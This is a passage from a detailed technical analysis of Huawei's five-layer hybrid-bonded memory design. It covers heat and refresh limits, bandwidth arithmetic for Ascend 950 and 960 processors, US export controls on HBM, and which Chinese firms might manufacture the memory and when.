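| up to 105°C | 8 ms | 36% |
| up to 115°C | 4 ms | 72% |

Refresh would limit a stack with a peak of 2.05 terabytes per second to about 1.86 below 85°C and 1.68 just above it. Refreshing banks in turn reduces the loss, because the other banks can keep working. But every refresh also uses energy, which heats the DRAM further.

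### What the controllers and the bonds change

The cold plate sits on top of the stack, so heat from the bottom layer has to pass through all the DRAM to reach it. Moving the memory controllers into that layer puts more heat in the worst place. SK hynix already treats the circuits that link its base die to the processor as a hot spot. ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix wants to embed a cooling component there that cuts thermal resistance by more than 30%. (Thermal resistance is the rise in temperature for each watt of heat.)

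Bonds without solder help heat escape because they avoid the filler around microbumps, which conducts heat poorly, while silicon conducts it well. If 28 watts flowed evenly up through a stack with HBM4's footprint, four 10-micrometre joints that conduct 1 watt per metre per degree would make the bottom layer about 8°C hotter. Four one-micrometre joints of silicon oxide, which conducts about 1.4 watts per metre per degree, would add only 0.6°C. The benefit grows with the number of joints, so a five-layer stack gains less than a taller one.

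Samsung's results suggest that the real benefit is smaller than this. Ahmad and colleagues report that, in Samsung's comparison, hybrid bonding reduced the thermal resistance of the stack by about 19% relative to thermo-compression bonding. With four times as many copper pads, which also conduct heat, the reduction was 29%. In a package with two GPU dies and eight HBM stacks, however, the total thermal resistance of the HBM fell by only 3.5% with air cooling and 7.7% with liquid cooling. The part inside the HBM fell by about 12.5% and the part caused by heat from the GPUs by about 10%, but the part from the rest of the system, including the cooling, rose by about 2%. Samsung estimates that the improvement would allow the coolant to be 1 to 2°C warmer or the package to use about 4% more power.

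Samsung also tested what happens when the base die uses more power, as it would with controllers inside. The neighboring processor accounted for 13% of the HBM's thermal resistance at normal base-die power, but only 5% when Samsung tripled that power. The stack's own heat therefore becomes the main problem when the base die uses more power, and cooling the processor better helps less.

### Simulations of DRAM on top of a processor

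Several recent papers simulate a harder case, in which DRAM is hybrid-bonded directly on top of computing cores. In one, He and colleagues modelled four DRAM layers with a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second on a 48-core logic die running a language model with 66 billion parameters. The logic reached about 89°C and the DRAM between 82 and 86°C, so part of the memory was above the refresh threshold. (The paper labels its temperatures °C, but values such as 361.79 are evidently in kelvins.) Neighbouring layers differed by only 1 or 2°C, partly because extra copper bonds with no electrical function carried heat between them.

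Good vertical conduction doesn't prevent hot spots. In the same study, the hottest areas of the stacked chip differed by up to 11.1°C, compared with 2.5°C in a chip without DRAM on top. Going from 24 to 72 cores raised the peak temperature by 23.3°C with stacked memory and 15.3°C without it. He and colleagues lowered the peak by up to 9.4°C by mixing powerful cores with more energy-efficient ones. Spreading the cores out also lowered it, but a reduction of about 10°C required 2.25 times the area.

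Other simulations put rough limits on the power such a stack can take, though the exact limit depends on the cooling. Liu, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference*, cap it at 0.7 watts per square millimetre to keep the DRAM below 85°C. The fastest designs in *DeepStack* (2026) stay under 0.8. Over the footprint of an HBM4 stack, 0.7 watts per square millimetre is about 99 watts. If Huawei's stack matched the 4.35 terabytes per second of Samsung's HBM4E and moved data as efficiently as SAIMEMORY's design, moving data would take about 24 watts. That would leave about 75 watts for reading the cells, refreshing them and running the controllers, which is probably plenty.

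Huawei would have a much tighter thermal margin if the stack sat on top of the processor. Long and colleagues found that the best HBM on top of a logic die running at 1.2 watts per square millimetre could deliver only 3.1 terabytes per second before the logic reached its limit of 105°C. Eight HBM4 stacks beside the same die delivered 14.9 terabytes per second. The title of Huawei's paper mentions memory controllers but no computing cores, so the stack more likely sits beside the processor, where five layers should be fairly easy to cool.

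## What the memory could do for Huawei's Ascend processors

Huawei had already designed memory for its AI processors before it submitted the conference paper. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, announced two kinds, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). Huawei pairs each with the same computing die to make two different processors. The Ascend 950PR uses HiBL and has 128 gigabytes of memory with 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. The Ascend 950DT, which uses HiZQ, has 144 gigabytes and 4 TB/s, according to 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026).

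Huawei intends the 950PR for processing prompts and for recommendation systems, and the 950DT for generating answers and for training. Since the two products share a die, comparing them shows fairly directly how much difference faster memory makes.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, the processor reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the processor can load a block of weights and apply it to thousands of tokens before loading the next block. In the second, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the processor has to load the weights again for every token.

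A model that reads 40 gigabytes of weights per token, at one byte per weight, needs about 800 trillion operations to process a 10,000-token prompt, not counting the work of relating the tokens to each other. An Ascend 950 would take 0.8 seconds at its peak of a thousand trillion 8-bit operations a second. Reading the weights once takes 25 milliseconds at the 950PR's bandwidth and 10 at the 950DT's. The 950DT's faster memory therefore saves at most 15 milliseconds out of more than 800.

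When decoding for a single user, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.08 milliseconds, but reading the weights still takes 25 milliseconds on the 950PR and 10 on the 950DT. The highest possible speed is the bandwidth divided by the 40 gigabytes of weights, which is 40 tokens a second for the 950PR and 100 for the 950DT. At 9.6 TB/s, the bandwidth reported for the coming Ascend 960, the limit would be 240 tokens a second.

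The model in this example could be much larger than 40 gigabytes. Many recent models contain numerous groups of weights, called "experts", but use only a few of them for each token. The unused experts take up capacity but no bandwidth.

Recommendation is a less obvious match for slow memory because its reads are scattered, although Xu describes it as needing a lot of computing and little bandwidth. Huawei also cut the smallest piece of memory the processor can access from 512 bytes to 128, so a program that needs only 128 bytes no longer has to read 512.

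### Many users and long conversations

Slow memory is much less of a disadvantage when a processor serves several users at once, because it reads the weights only once for each round of tokens. With ten users, the 950DT can generate 1,000 tokens a second in total. If weights were the only thing to read, arithmetic would become the limit at about 125 users on the 950DT and 310 on the 950PR. Above about 310 users, both would generate 12,500 tokens a second in total, and the cheaper memory would be the better purchase for buyers who could accept slower answers.

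Stored context prevents this. Each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, the KV cache, which the processor also rereads for every token. If each conversation took up 2 gigabytes, the processor would read 40 gigabytes of weights and 100 gigabytes of context per round with 50 users. The 950DT then couldn't generate more than 2,000 tokens a second in total, however many users there were, because each token would require reading 2 gigabytes of context.

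The processor runs out of memory before it reaches that point. The table uses the reported figures for the Ascend 960 and assumes that model weights and conversations fill the memory completely.

| Processor | Capacity | Bandwidth | Users that fit | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 44 | 12.5 | 550 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 52 | 28 | 1,440 |
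| Ascend 960 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 124 | 33 | 4,130 |

The 950DT has only an eighth more memory than the 950PR but generates 2.6 times as many tokens. Extra capacity without extra bandwidth lets more people use the processor at once, but each gets a slower answer. Huawei also lists a 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT with the same 4 TB/s, according to the research group Epoch AI. In this example, it would serve 28 users at 42 tokens a second each, or about 1,170 in total. It has a third less memory than the larger 950DT but generates only about a fifth fewer tokens.

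For mixture-of-experts models, serving many users at once is less efficient than the table suggests. Different users' tokens need different experts, so the processor has to read more than 40 gigabytes of weights per round. Operators can spread the experts over many processors, so that each processor holds only a few experts and reads them for many users.

When different processors handle the two phases, the stored context has to move from one to the other. According to Xu, each Ascend 950 connects to other processors at 2 TB/s, which Epoch AI takes to mean 1 TB/s in each direction. At that rate, a 2-gigabyte context would take about 2 milliseconds to move, far less than the 0.8 seconds that prefill takes.

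### What has shipped

The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. TrendForce reports that the Atlas 350, a card with this processor, has 112 gigabytes of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth. Both figures are exactly seven eighths of what Huawei announced, so the card may use seven of eight equal memory modules. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but switching off a faulty or surplus module would be an ordinary way to sell more of the chips.

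Huawei calls HiBL a low-cost HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to the LPDDR used in phones. The older Ascend 910C has the same memory capacity as the 950PR and twice the bandwidth. In a picture that supposedly shows the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the computing dies for HBM, though the picture may not be genuine. The 950PR's bandwidth doesn't require HBM, since Nvidia gets 1.6 TB/s from ordinary graphics memory in one product. Epoch AI allows that HiBL could instead be a custom hybrid, but if its main view is right, Huawei uses the term "HBM" more loosely than the memory makers do.

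The 950DT came later, and in June WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported that it would reach Huawei's cloud service in August. Huawei later said that commercial service on Ascend 950 clusters would start on 30 September in China and 30 November in other countries, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the first cluster built on the 950DT began operating in November. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) and serves foreign customers from a coastal city in southern China.

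Foreign customers can rent time on processors that never leave China, so this need not conflict with *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

HiZQ 2.0 is apparently in use, though perhaps not yet in large numbers or at its full capacity. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 are the 96-gigabyte version, and estimates their number at about 320,000 out of 1.5 million Ascend processors in total. Most of Huawei's large installations are older. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports more than 1,000 deployed systems based on the 910C, each linking hundreds of processors into one computer.

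### The memory of the Ascend 960

Xu said in 2025 that the Ascend 960 would have twice the memory capacity and bandwidth of the 950. He also described a system of 15,488 Ascend 960 processors with 4,460 terabytes of memory, which works out to 288 gigabytes each.

The Ascend 960's bandwidth is less certain. Twice the 950DT's bandwidth would be 8 TB/s, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists 9.6 TB/s. The higher figure is probably right, because Xu planned for the Ascend 970 to have at least 1.5 times the 960's bandwidth, and Epoch AI gives the 970's planned bandwidth as 14.4 TB/s, exactly 1.5 times 9.6.

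Huawei has since split the 960 into two products and brought both launches forward. The 960DT will come out in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the suffixes mean the same as in the 950 series, the 288 gigabytes and 9.6 TB/s belong to the 960DT. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will do 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as expected. That helps with prefill but barely helps decoding for a few users.

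A newer system figure only roughly matches the 288 gigabytes per processor. *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026) describes a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 processors with up to 1 petabyte of HBM, or about 244 gigabytes per processor. At 288 gigabytes each, the total would be 1.18 petabytes. Huawei may have rounded down, or this system may use processors with somewhat less memory.

None of these figures requires a new kind of memory. The 96-gigabyte 950DT has four places for HBM stacks, according to Epoch AI. If the 144-gigabyte version also has four, each of its stacks holds 36 gigabytes and delivers 1 TB/s, which takes about 7.8 Gb/s on each of 1,024 pins. Twice as many of these stacks would hold 288 gigabytes. To reach Huawei's target of 9.6 TB/s, their pins would have to run 20% faster, at 9.4 Gb/s, which is within the range of HBM3E. Huawei has not confirmed whether the 960 uses HiZQ, according to Tom's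 Hardware.

### Testing the design against the 960

Any bandwidth estimate has to assume a pin speed. At 4 Gb/s, each stack would provide 2.05 TB/s, the same as the HBM4 standard. Five stacks would then provide 10.2 TB/s, enough for the Ascend 960, but each stack would have to hold about 58 gigabytes to reach a total of 288.

That is far more than a five-layer stack is likely to hold. Four DRAM layers like those in Samsung's HBM4 hold 12 gigabytes, so five stacks would hold 60, about a fifth of the 960's 288 gigabytes. Even Samsung's HBM4E holds only 48 gigabytes per stack. Twenty-four of the small stacks would hold 288 gigabytes, but they would provide 49 TB/s, five times the 960's bandwidth, and take up three times the space of eight ordinary stacks.

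A different pin speed changes the number of stacks but doesn't solve the problem.

| Assumed per-pin rate | Stacks needed for 9.6 TB/s | Capacity each would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 19 | 15 GB |
| 2 Gb/s | 10 | 29 GB |
| 4 Gb/s | 5 | 58 GB |
| 8 Gb/s | 3 | 96 GB |

The required capacity comes near that of a five-layer stack only at about 1 Gb/s per pin, and it would make little sense to build 4,096 pins per stack and run them so slowly. If the 960's bandwidth is 8 TB/s after all, the mismatch gets worse, because four stacks at 4 Gb/s per pin would be enough and each would need 72 gigabytes. The table also assumes that the full bandwidth reaches the processor. If the 4,096 pins connect only the controllers and the DRAM inside the stack, a narrower external link could reduce the bandwidth available to the processor.

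So a memory with five layers of ordinary size is very unlikely to be the 960's only memory. The timing also raises doubts, because Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the same quarter as the conference talk, and the chip's memory must be in production by now or very soon. A conference paper can describe a memory that is already in production, but *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) mentions reports that the next Ascend will still rely mostly on Korean HBM.

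No public source links the design to any Ascend product. 王 calls the connection unclear. Faisal describes the paper as the "research face" of Huawei's plans for Ascend memory, but gives no evidence except that both come from Huawei.

### What else the memory could be for

The design could still suit the 960 if "5-Layer" refers to only part of a taller stack. Three groups of four DRAM layers would hold 36 gigabytes, and eight stacks would hold 288. Each pin would then need to run at only 2.3 Gb/s. But 2,048 pins at 4.7 Gb/s would provide the same bandwidth, so it is hard to see why Huawei would double the width.

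Huawei could also use larger layers. With the 12-gigabyte layers from the Peking University simulation, a stack with four DRAM layers would hold 48 gigabytes, and six stacks would hold 288 gigabytes, with pins running at 3.1 Gb/s. But each layer measures 480 square millimetres, so six stacks would cover 2,880 square millimetres, compared with about 1,130 for eight stacks of HBM4 size. The larger layers would also lower the yield.

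Huawei could also use small stacks as fast memory alongside a larger, slower memory. Five stacks of 12 gigabytes at 4 Gb/s would hold the 40 gigabytes of weights from the earlier example and ten conversations. Each of the ten users would get about 170 tokens a second, compared with 33 on a fully loaded Ascend 960. The total would be about 1,700 tokens a second, less than half of the 960's. A processor like this would suit people who will pay more for quick answers. It could move a conversation to the slower memory until the user's next message.

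Another candidate is a later Ascend. Huawei plans the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029, and Epoch AI expects the 990 in 2030 to be the first Ascend with stacked computing layers. Stacking makes it harder to supply the processor with data, because a processor beside its memory receives data only through its edges. Doubling a die's length and width can quadruple its area and computing power, but only doubles the length of its edges. Memory bonded to the face of the die avoids this limit, because the number of connections can grow with the area. Engineers who can bond memory wafers to a layer of controllers already have some of the skills needed to build such a processor, though cooling it would be much harder.

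The memory may instead be a research chip that Huawei never intended to sell. That possibility and use in a later Ascend both seem more likely than use in the Ascend 960, because neither requires the stack to match capacities that Huawei announced in 2025.

### Why bandwidth is a good place for Huawei to compete

If Huawei can eventually manufacture the design, it would improve memory bandwidth, where the company is already closest to Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B300 does 4-bit arithmetic 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950, but has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which would make their bandwidth per dollar about the same. Huawei's price is a guess, and Nvidia probably gets more out of its hardware because its software is better, but the gap in decoding is clearly smaller than the gap in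 arithmetic speed.

Nvidia's next processor, Rubin, widens the gap again with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than twice what Huawei plans for the Ascend 960. Eight of Huawei's 4,096-pin stacks would match that at 5.4 Gb/s per pin, less than half the pin speed of Samsung's fastest HBM4. At 12 gigabytes each, though, the eight stacks would hold only 96 gigabytes, so large models would have to be spread over many processors. Huawei is better prepared for this than most because it already builds systems that link hundreds of processors and plans others with thousands.

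## Who could manufacture it and how close it is to production

Huawei has not named the company that made its five-layer memory. US export rules keep the three big HBM suppliers from selling to Huawei and restrict the machines a Chinese manufacturer could use to replace those suppliers.

### What the US rules cover

The US first restricted sales of HBM to China on 2 December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau argues that HBM gives advanced AI models the memory capacity and bandwidth they need, and that such models could help with military intelligence, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and weapons of mass destruction. Exporters had until the end of December to comply with the HBM restrictions.

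The US export rule covers HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). An HBM4 stack running at the standard's speed delivers about 14.5. A 4,096-pin stack with the same footprint would reach the limit with its pins running at only 0.55 Gb/s, so any HBM fast enough to be useful in AI processors is well above it.

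The rule also applies to Samsung and SK hynix, even though they are South Korean companies. The US claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or tools, and Covington explains that these goods now include foreign-made HBM. According to the same document, the bureau presumes that the maker of any integrated circuit used at least one such tool, so a memory maker would have great difficulty arguing that its factory is an exception.

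The US also placed new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List, so they can't receive US-controlled goods without a licence.

A less conspicuous change to the definition of advanced DRAM affects Huawei's design quite directly. US rules restrict what suppliers may ship to Chinese factories that make "advanced-node" chips. DRAM used to count as advanced if its process had a half-pitch, a measure of feature size, of 18 nanometres or less. A factory could therefore keep an older process, stack its DRAM in three dimensions and stay outside the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap by replacing the half-pitch test with two others. DRAM now counts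 as advanced if its memory cells are smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if it stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. For a stack, this density is the total capacity of all the layers divided by the footprint.

Stacked memory easily exceeds this limit. One layer of SK hynix's HBM3 holds 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so two layers exceed it. A stack with HBM4's footprint exceeds it at about 5 gigabytes. Four modern DRAM layers would hold 12 gigabytes, or 0.68 gigabits per square millimetre of that footprint. A factory that bonds DRAM wafers for Huawei therefore probably counts as advanced, even if its DRAM process is old, and its suppliers would need licences for equipment they could otherwise sell to it more freely.

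The rule changes of early 2025 mainly concerned processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified the December rule in January, and a month later it corrected the list entry that covers AI chips and HBM, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The January rule presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI processor unless its designer or packager can show otherwise. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes one way to show this: a manufacturer that packages the chip outside China attests that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chips without HBM get a higher limit, starting at 35 billion. According to SemiAnalysis, South Korea has also tightened its controls since the December rule.

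### Dependence on Korean memory

The three suppliers that these rules keep out of China hold nearly all of the HBM market, and SK hynix alone holds about half. HBM3E, the generation that Chinese companies are now trying to make, still accounted for most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

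The Information reported that Huawei has told some customers that its Ascend 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix memory (Stan, 2026, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*). Both memory makers told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK hynix said it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The Next Web, which published Stan's article, says it has not verified the report.

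If the report is right, Huawei is planning its next flagship, the 960DT, around memory it isn't allowed to buy. The 960DT is due in the same quarter as the conference talk, so Huawei probably doesn't expect large quantities of domestic HBM, of any design, by then.

### CXMT's progress

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), based in Hefei, is the Chinese company closest to making HBM in volume. It is already a large producer of ordinary DRAM. 李 reports that its share of global DRAM revenue rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% a year later, making it the fourth-largest supplier.

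HBM has been much harder for CXMT. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners. CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027, which would have left it three to four years behind the leaders. Some reports at the time put CXMT's yield only slightly below Samsung's.

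Those reports now look too optimistic. In a June analysis for SemiAnalysis, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) found that CXMT was still struggling to supply HBM3 with eight DRAM layers reliably and was having even more trouble with twelve. They thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3 in favor of HBM3E, because customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

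In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. In late October, Reuters reported that several Chinese chip designers had received samples and that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months. The two accounts are compatible if the August output consisted of samples. CXMT is ahead of its 2025 schedule if its product is counted as HBM3E, but one of Reuters' sources said that it performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

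Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, according to Reuters' sources, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. Wang and colleagues had earlier estimated about 25% for eight-layer HBM3, assuming that 35% of the DRAM chips are good and that 70% of the stacks built from good chips work. The agreement gives some support to both estimates, although one comes from anonymous sources and the other from a model.

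Reuters' sources said that CXMT is going into production despite the low yield because Chinese AI chip designers can't get enough advanced memory to increase their output. Its HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign equivalents. In September, Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised AI chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs made it harder to expand production.

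### How much HBM China could make

Wang and colleagues also estimate how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. The last column of the table shows the equivalent number of finished stacks, assuming about 450 chips per wafer (based on HBM4's footprint), eight DRAM layers per stack and no improvement in yield.

| End of | All DRAM wafers per month | HBM wafers per month | HBM stacks per month |
|---|---|---|---|
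| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 410,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 760,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 1,380,000 |

CXMT's production rate for the end of 2026 would be enough for about 100,000 processors a month with four stacks each, or about 50,000 with eight. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026 works out to 125,000 a month. On these assumptions, CXMT could supply a substantial part of Huawei's needs, but Huawei would have to compete for the memory with Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers. The same wafers would also yield fewer stacks of twelve-layer HBM3E.

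The later rows depend heavily on the Chinese government. CXMT earns more from ordinary DRAM and gets over three times as many bits per wafer from it, so it has little commercial reason to switch to HBM. The prospectus for its stock market listing allocates 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) to production lines and DRAM research without mentioning HBM. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers to grow from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. That is plausible, but they assume that the state will push CXMT to help Chinese AI companies.

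According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, no Chinese company currently makes HBM in volume. Yet Huawei ships processors with memory it calls its own, and it has not named a source for that memory either. Epoch AI estimates that about 320,000 units of the Ascend 950DT will ship in 2026. If each has four stacks, they will need almost 1.3 million stacks. A Chinese manufacturer may be producing more than outsiders realise, the estimate may be too high, or some of the DRAM may come from foreign stock that Huawei bought before the controls. Public information doesn't settle this, so any account of Huawei's supply chain could be missing an important company.

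### Who could supply the wafers and bond them

Huawei's design needs DRAM wafers, at least one logic wafer if the memory controllers are inside the stack, and a factory that can bond them. One manufacturer could do everything, or several could share the work.

CXMT is an obvious candidate to make the DRAM, and it also has a paper at ISSCC 2027. 李 reports that the paper describes a 32-gigabit DDR5 chip with wafer-to-wafer hybrid copper bonding, the joining method named in Huawei's title. The chip also has vertical transistors with the gate wrapped around them, which could make memory cells smaller, and it runs at 9.2 Gb/s per pin. ISSCC's selection rule applies to this paper too, so CXMT must have working bonded DRAM wafers.

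Huawei's stack is still a considerable step beyond that. SK hynix has a comparable DDR5 design in the programme, with the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another. If CXMT divides its chip the same way, it has to bond two wafers at one joint, whereas Huawei's stack has four joints and needs thinning between them. 李 cautions that the two companies' structures and processes differ, so even this comparison is uncertain.

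CXMT has a second paper, on a 17.6 Gb/s-per-pin interface for LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power memory for phones. That is slightly faster per pin than Samsung's HBM4E, though on far fewer pins. So if Huawei's pins turn out to be slow, a general lack of skill with fast circuits in China probably isn't the reason.

A forecast by Wang and colleagues also points towards CXMT. In June, five months before the conference programme came out, they wrote that Huawei and CXMT would have custom HBM that does not follow JEDEC's standards, and that this would let the two companies make up their disadvantage in bandwidth. Huawei's paper fits the forecast well, but it is unclear from the wording of the forecast whether they meant a joint product or one from each company.

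The other main candidate is XMC, a chip manufacturer in Wuhan. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that XMC was producing HBM wafers for Huawei and that another Chinese company, SJSemi, was packaging them. Their capacity was enough for research but not for high volume, though they planned to expand. Both companies are on the Entity List, which limits their access to equipment with American content. This would seriously hinder mass production but have much less effect on making a few experimental wafers.

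Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* groups XMC with YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, and predicts that they and CXMT will be able to produce HBM3 in volume in 2026 or 2027. YMTC may have the most useful experience for Huawei's design, because it has for years made flash memory by bonding a wafer of cells to a wafer of control circuits. According to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, which cites Nikkei, half the capacity of YMTC's new plant will go to DRAM, and the company intends to use its packaging expertise to enter the HBM business. One of YMTC's suppliers told Nikkei that good DRAM and HBM from the company were only a matter of time. The supplier has an interest in saying so, but YMTC's record with bonded flash makes the claim somewhat more credible.

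The logic layer is probably the easier part to source. DIGITIMES reported that CXMT had passed its base-die technology to contract manufacturers including Nexchip, so Chinese foundries can make at least a simple base die. Nexchip is backed by the Hefei authorities and by PSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that worked on SAIMEMORY's nine-wafer stack. Sixty-four memory controllers need much more logic than a simple base die, but with slow pins they might not need a very advanced process.

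Analysts disagree about whether stacking will hold China back. Wang and colleagues call die stacking the main obstacle for CXMT's HBM, but they expect packaging to be relatively manageable, partly because CXMT and its packaging partners face fewer export controls there. Tom's Hardware thinks packaging, the final stage, could limit supply even if the DRAM is good enough. Neither argument fully applies to Huawei's design, which uses wafer-on-wafer bonding. This bonding needs the polishing, etching and cleanliness of a chip factory, so a packaging company would struggle to do it, and the lighter controls on packaging equipment may not help much. But it avoids placing thin, fragile chips one at a time, the step where ordinary HBM stacks tend to crack and warp.

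### The yield that whole wafers require

CXMT's low HBM yield matters more for a wafer-on-wafer stack than for an ordinary one, because the manufacturer can't leave out bad chips. Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's DRAM chips for HBM3 are good. At that rate, if Huawei's stack has four DRAM layers, a 90% yield for the logic layer and 98% for each joint, only about 1.2% of stacks would work, too few for any company to sell the product.

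CXMT gets much higher yields with simpler chips. DIGITIMES cited Chinese reports that over 80% of CXMT's DDR5 chips were good in 2025. At an 80% yield, about a third of Huawei's stacks would work. The design is therefore realistic only if its DRAM layers are closer to ordinary memory than to the harder-to-make chips in CXMT's HBM3. The design's slow pins might help, because chips that fail a test at high speed could still pass at a lower speed.

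With such layers, the design could even save DRAM, which is scarce in China. If 80% of DRAM chips are good, a manufacturer would use about 12 for every working four-layer stack. An ordinary eight-layer stack would use about 14 if 70% of the stacks built from tested chips work. If Huawei's pins run at 4 Gb/s, its stack would have about twice the bandwidth of an HBM3E stack, so each terabyte per second would take less than half as much DRAM. But Huawei would get less capacity.

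### Which candidate is most likely

Huawei's paper lists no CXMT engineers as authors, which is weak evidence that CXMT didn't make the DRAM. CXMT presents two papers under its own name at the same conference, so its engineers might be expected to appear on Huawei's paper if it had. But Huawei could have listed only the people who designed the circuits.

The maker of Huawei's design is unknown, and XMC and CXMT are guesses based on their skills. XMC seems a slightly better fit for the conference chip because it already worked on HBM for Huawei in 2025, at the scale a research paper needs. CXMT would be the more natural choice for mass production because it has far more DRAM capacity than any other company in China.

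### What measured silicon shows

The best evidence that the memory exists is that ISSCC, according to 李, does not accept designs based on simulations alone. Someone must therefore have bonded at least a few five-layer stacks that worked well enough for Huawei to test. That puts the design ahead of the many stacked memories that have only been simulated.

Huawei may have only a few working stacks. One set of five bonded wafers has about 450 stacks with HBM4's footprint. Even at a yield of 1.2%, far too low for production, five or six of them would work, which could be enough for a paper. The selection rule also doesn't show how long the joints last under years of heating and cooling, or what a stack costs. The title doesn't indicate whether Huawei ran all 64 channels at full speed at once, which is a much harder test of power supply and cooling than running a few.

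Published comments on the design's readiness are cautious. Faisal quotes Bloomberg as writing that "how far the design has been put into practice is unclear". Faisal also cites an unnamed KAIST professor, who said that proving a technology in a paper is different from mass-producing it. According to 李, getting from a paper to mass production usually requires a stable manufacturing process, acceptable yield and cost, and customer approval.

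Huawei could get through the last of these, customer approval, faster than a memory company such as Samsung, which has to convince Nvidia that its HBM works, because Huawei would be approving memory for its own processors.

### How soon products followed earlier papers

Established memory makers often present HBM at ISSCC when it is already a product or close to becoming one. Samsung showed its HBM4 there in February 2026 and by July had reported expanded HBM4 sales, according to Reuters. It will present its HBM4E there in February 2027, nine months after customers received samples.

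The interval was longer when the technology was new. SK hynix presented the first HBM at ISSCC in February 2014, and the first graphics card to use it, from AMD, went on sale 16 months later, in June 2015, even though SK hynix had been making DRAM for decades and had AMD as a partner from the start.

The evidence suggests that Huawei's memory is not close to production. Its stack differs from existing HBM in nearly every respect, there are no reports of samples, and Huawei's next flagship processor will reportedly depend on Korean memory. Publication could still mean that the design is nearly ready if Huawei follows Samsung's habit of keeping designs secret until competitors can no longer gain much from them. But a company can also publish because it has no product to protect, which seems more likely here.

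CXMT's experience also suggests a longer wait. It had HBM3 samples in October 2025 but still makes no HBM in volume more than a year later, even though it stacks chips with a conventional method that its rivals mastered years ago. Huawei's manufacturer would have to mass-produce memory using hybrid bonding, which SK hynix does not yet use in the HBM it sells. 王 reports that SK hynix, in an August article on its website, expected large-scale use to begin with HBM4E or HBM5. One of its executives said the same month that he did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E.

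Mass production before 2028 would therefore be surprising. SAIMEMORY and its partners allow two years between prototype and production, and the same interval counted from Huawei's talk would put mass production in early 2029. Small-volume production for Huawei's own systems could start sooner, perhaps in 2028, because Huawei needs no outside customer and may tolerate a low yield.
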